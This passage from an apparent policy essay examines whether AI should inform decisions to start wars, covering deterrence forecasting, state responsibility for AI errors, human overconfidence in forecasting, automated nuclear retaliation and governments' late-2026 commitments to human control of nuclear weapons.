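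Whether troops deter or provoke a rival depends largely on why the rival is acting. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders recognise when a rival is afraid of them, by finding patterns in its behaviour that analysts miss. Their brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a collection of policy advice for the Australian government, supports the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, so it remains a hypothesis. They also warn that leaders who rely too heavily on AI may neglect the face-to-face meetings that build trust.

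### Who answers for a mistaken war?

Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many states and scholars also accept force just before an attack, if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expect governments to use algorithms to estimate whether a rival's preparations will lead to an attack. That estimate would cover only part of the legal test, because even a 90% chance of attack does not show that diplomacy or a higher alert level would fail.

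In her brief for Erskine's collection, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, says an AI system could be wrong because of poor training, data poisoned by another state, or an unintended interaction with another AI system. She thinks a state that used force because of such an error would probably have broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. A government that never tested its system would presumably find that hard to show. Deeks recommends open reviews after errors and contracts that let defence ministries see how suppliers trained their systems.

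The state's responsibility abroad doesn't settle which official is to blame at home. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that AI will spread judgment across so many engineers, analysts and officers that "everyone is responsible, and no one is". Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, add that a government may be unable to explain a war if it cannot explain the output that persuaded it to fight. A British inquiry could re-examine the government's reasons for joining the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such inquiries depend on records of meetings and advice, as Sarah Logan notes in research that Erskine and Miller summarise. Where AI leaves gaps in those records, she proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law.

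Deeks and colleagues suggest that an algorithm able to explain its recommendations might also help a state account for its use of force. A stored forecast with its data and reasons would be easier to examine than a conversation between a president and a friend. But the explanation would have to describe what actually produced the recommendation, not just sound convincing.

The Dutch government wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud because its detection software made mistakes, and many of them had no way to challenge the decision. The prime minister and his cabinet took responsibility and resigned, but only after the damage was done. A foreign country that a secret forecast wrongly identified as an attacker would have even less chance to object.

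### Should people keep the decision?

The argument for leaving decisions on war to people does not depend on machines being bad at forecasting. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Slotkin's office of a bill in the US Congress, takes the strictest position, arguing that some command decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a decision on war needs judgment about values as well as prediction. More data can improve a prediction, but it cannot determine how many lives a country should risk for a province. In a democracy, voters leave that choice to leaders they can later remove.

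Johnson (2022) expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur in practice. For example, a system that condenses a thousand intercepted messages into a one-page brief has to select what matters, so a president who reads only the brief has already left some of the judgment to the system. Neil Renic, in Erskine and Miller's collection, fears that leaders who depend on such systems will never develop the moral and political wisdom decisions on war need.

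The best reply is that people have a poor record too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 63,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. They would have scored better on those statements by answering 50% every time.

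Such errors can change decisions. Suppose an operation would gain 50 if it succeeded and lose 100 if it failed. An official who puts the chance of success at 90% expects an average gain of 35. If the true chance is 57%, the average result is a loss of 14.5.

Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman's *War and Chance* recounts that senior officials kept repeating the phrase as they debated whether to go ahead. One reader could take it to mean 30% and another 60%. Before the invasion of Iraq, senior American officials simply assumed their army could easily stabilise the country. Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders considering war analyse false alarms and missed threats as carefully as health officials routinely do.

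The survey measured quick intuitions, not considered advice. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, and training officials is much easier than replacing them.

The officials' mistakes were also mistakes of prediction, the part of a decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay already expect machines to take over. These mistakes are a good reason to give leaders machine forecasts, or at least to score human forecasts. They do not show whether leaders value the wrong things, which a Brier score cannot measure.

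### Advice under conditions

Peters would never let a machine order a nuclear strike, but he would give commanders its forecasts as one input among several. If AI predicts an enemy's reactions better than people do, he argues, "it's irresponsible not to use" it. Nobody can score forecasts of how a nuclear war would unfold, whether they come from AI or human experts, so this objection to using AI gives no reason to prefer the experts. A government could first compare the two on smaller crises, though the skill of either might not carry over to a nuclear one.

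Tshilidzi Marwala, who warned that forecasts of conflict can help cause it, sets four conditions in United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026).

1. Policymakers must be able to see which factors drive a forecast and how uncertain it is.
2. Institutions must know who built the model, on what data and assumptions, and how well it has performed.
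3. Leaders must not let the system take over their political responsibility.
4. Developers must keep monitoring and updating it as the causes of conflict change.

The fourth condition is hard to meet for wars between states, because developers would have to wait decades for enough new cases. Meeting the third means overcoming automation bias, and if Johnson is right, officials may not notice when they have started to let a forecast settle the decision.

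Benjamin Zala, in another brief for Erskine's collection, would instead limit what governments use AI warnings for. He suggests using them to work out how to move forces out of danger, or to check that a rival is keeping an arms control agreement. A false alarm would then usually lead to wasted fuel and lost sleep rather than war. This works even if nobody understands the model, but a government under attack would be tempted to ignore the limit.

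Deeks advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines make fewer mistakes, partly because an enemy may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. This test is practical for shooting down incoming missiles, where engineers can run thousands of trials. But there is no agreed list of right and wrong past decisions to start a war, so nobody could say whether people or machines make fewer mistakes in making them.

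### Could a machine supply the judgment?

In an interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay asked when people will automate judgment, or whether parts of it cannot be automated. Karina Vold, whose work appears in Erskine and Miller's collection, argues that AI could improve commanders' strategic reasoning by narrowing and ranking their options and making up for fatigue and emotion. Ranking options itself requires judgment about which outcomes are better.

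In tests by CSIS and Scale AI, language models recommended responses to crises, and each recommendation implied a view of which risks were worth taking. A leader who follows such a recommendation relies on the priorities it reflects, even if, as Erskine and Miller argue, the model exercises no judgment because it only predicts the next symbol in a sequence.

A better objection is that nobody chose those priorities and that they are unstable, since the models in those tests often changed their answers when asked again. A future model might consistently apply values that a cabinet had set, but the judgment would still come from the cabinet. The cabinet would have to decide beforehand how to value situations it had never faced, which is the difficulty Goldfarb and Lindsay see in war generally.

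Some strategists would accept that difficulty for one decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs an automated system to retaliate if a nuclear attack kills its leaders. At its strongest, their argument is that dead leaders cannot exercise judgment, so the choice is between a judgment they made calmly in advance and none. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. If it lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official.

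Automation could also make threats more believable, as speeding did for Schelling's driver. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. When the threat was automated, the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. MPs were nine points more likely to back down, although on average they did not find the threat more credible.

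Schwartz and Horowitz still want NATO to avoid such systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. The benefit also depends on the enemy knowing the machine exists. A government can hardly prove that without exposing its software to attack, and a government without such a machine has an incentive to claim it has one.

*Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, by Deeks (2024), considers missiles that may arrive so fast that only an autonomous system can respond in time. That response might itself start a war, and whoever switched the system on would in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. Deeks advises any state considering such a system to check whether its own law allows its leader to delegate that decision.

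### The rules in late 2026

AI already contributes to strategic planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, under human authority. Rhombus Power, a security consultancy, has reportedly tested systems that try to anticipate enemy attacks. Scale AI sells Defense Llama, a language model for military planning and finding an adversary's weaknesses. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller still called a direct role for AI in decisions to start a war speculative, though they considered it inevitable.

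Most existing rules concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects governments' commitments.

| Country | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | Keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in nuclear matters (2026) |
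| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024, jointly with the United States) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

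The list contains no commitment from Israel or North Korea, and the other commitments differ in what they cover. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a machine could recommend a launch without breaching their statement. The American, British and French promise of 2022 also covers the actions that inform the decision, but it does not specify how much a person must check.

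Governments have not agreed on a term for the human role in these decisions. Lin (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they focus on what the person should do. Russia opposes that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association reports that there are no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on enforcing the principle of human control.

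*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records the US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section is titled a "sense of Congress", which normally means a statement of opinion rather than an enforceable ban.

Congress may ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence bill includes such a ban, but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

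Even a firm ban on automated launches would not cover the advice AI gives leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient", and its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A third article from the association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear states and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

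Outside the nuclear field, the rules mostly cover weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026. In 2023, 51 countries signed a declaration on military AI that dealt with weapons systems. A non-binding 2024 document, which 61 states support, also mentions the risk that AI could lower the threshold for conflict. None of these measures limits how much weight a president or prime minister may give to a machine's advice when deciding whether to start a conventional war.
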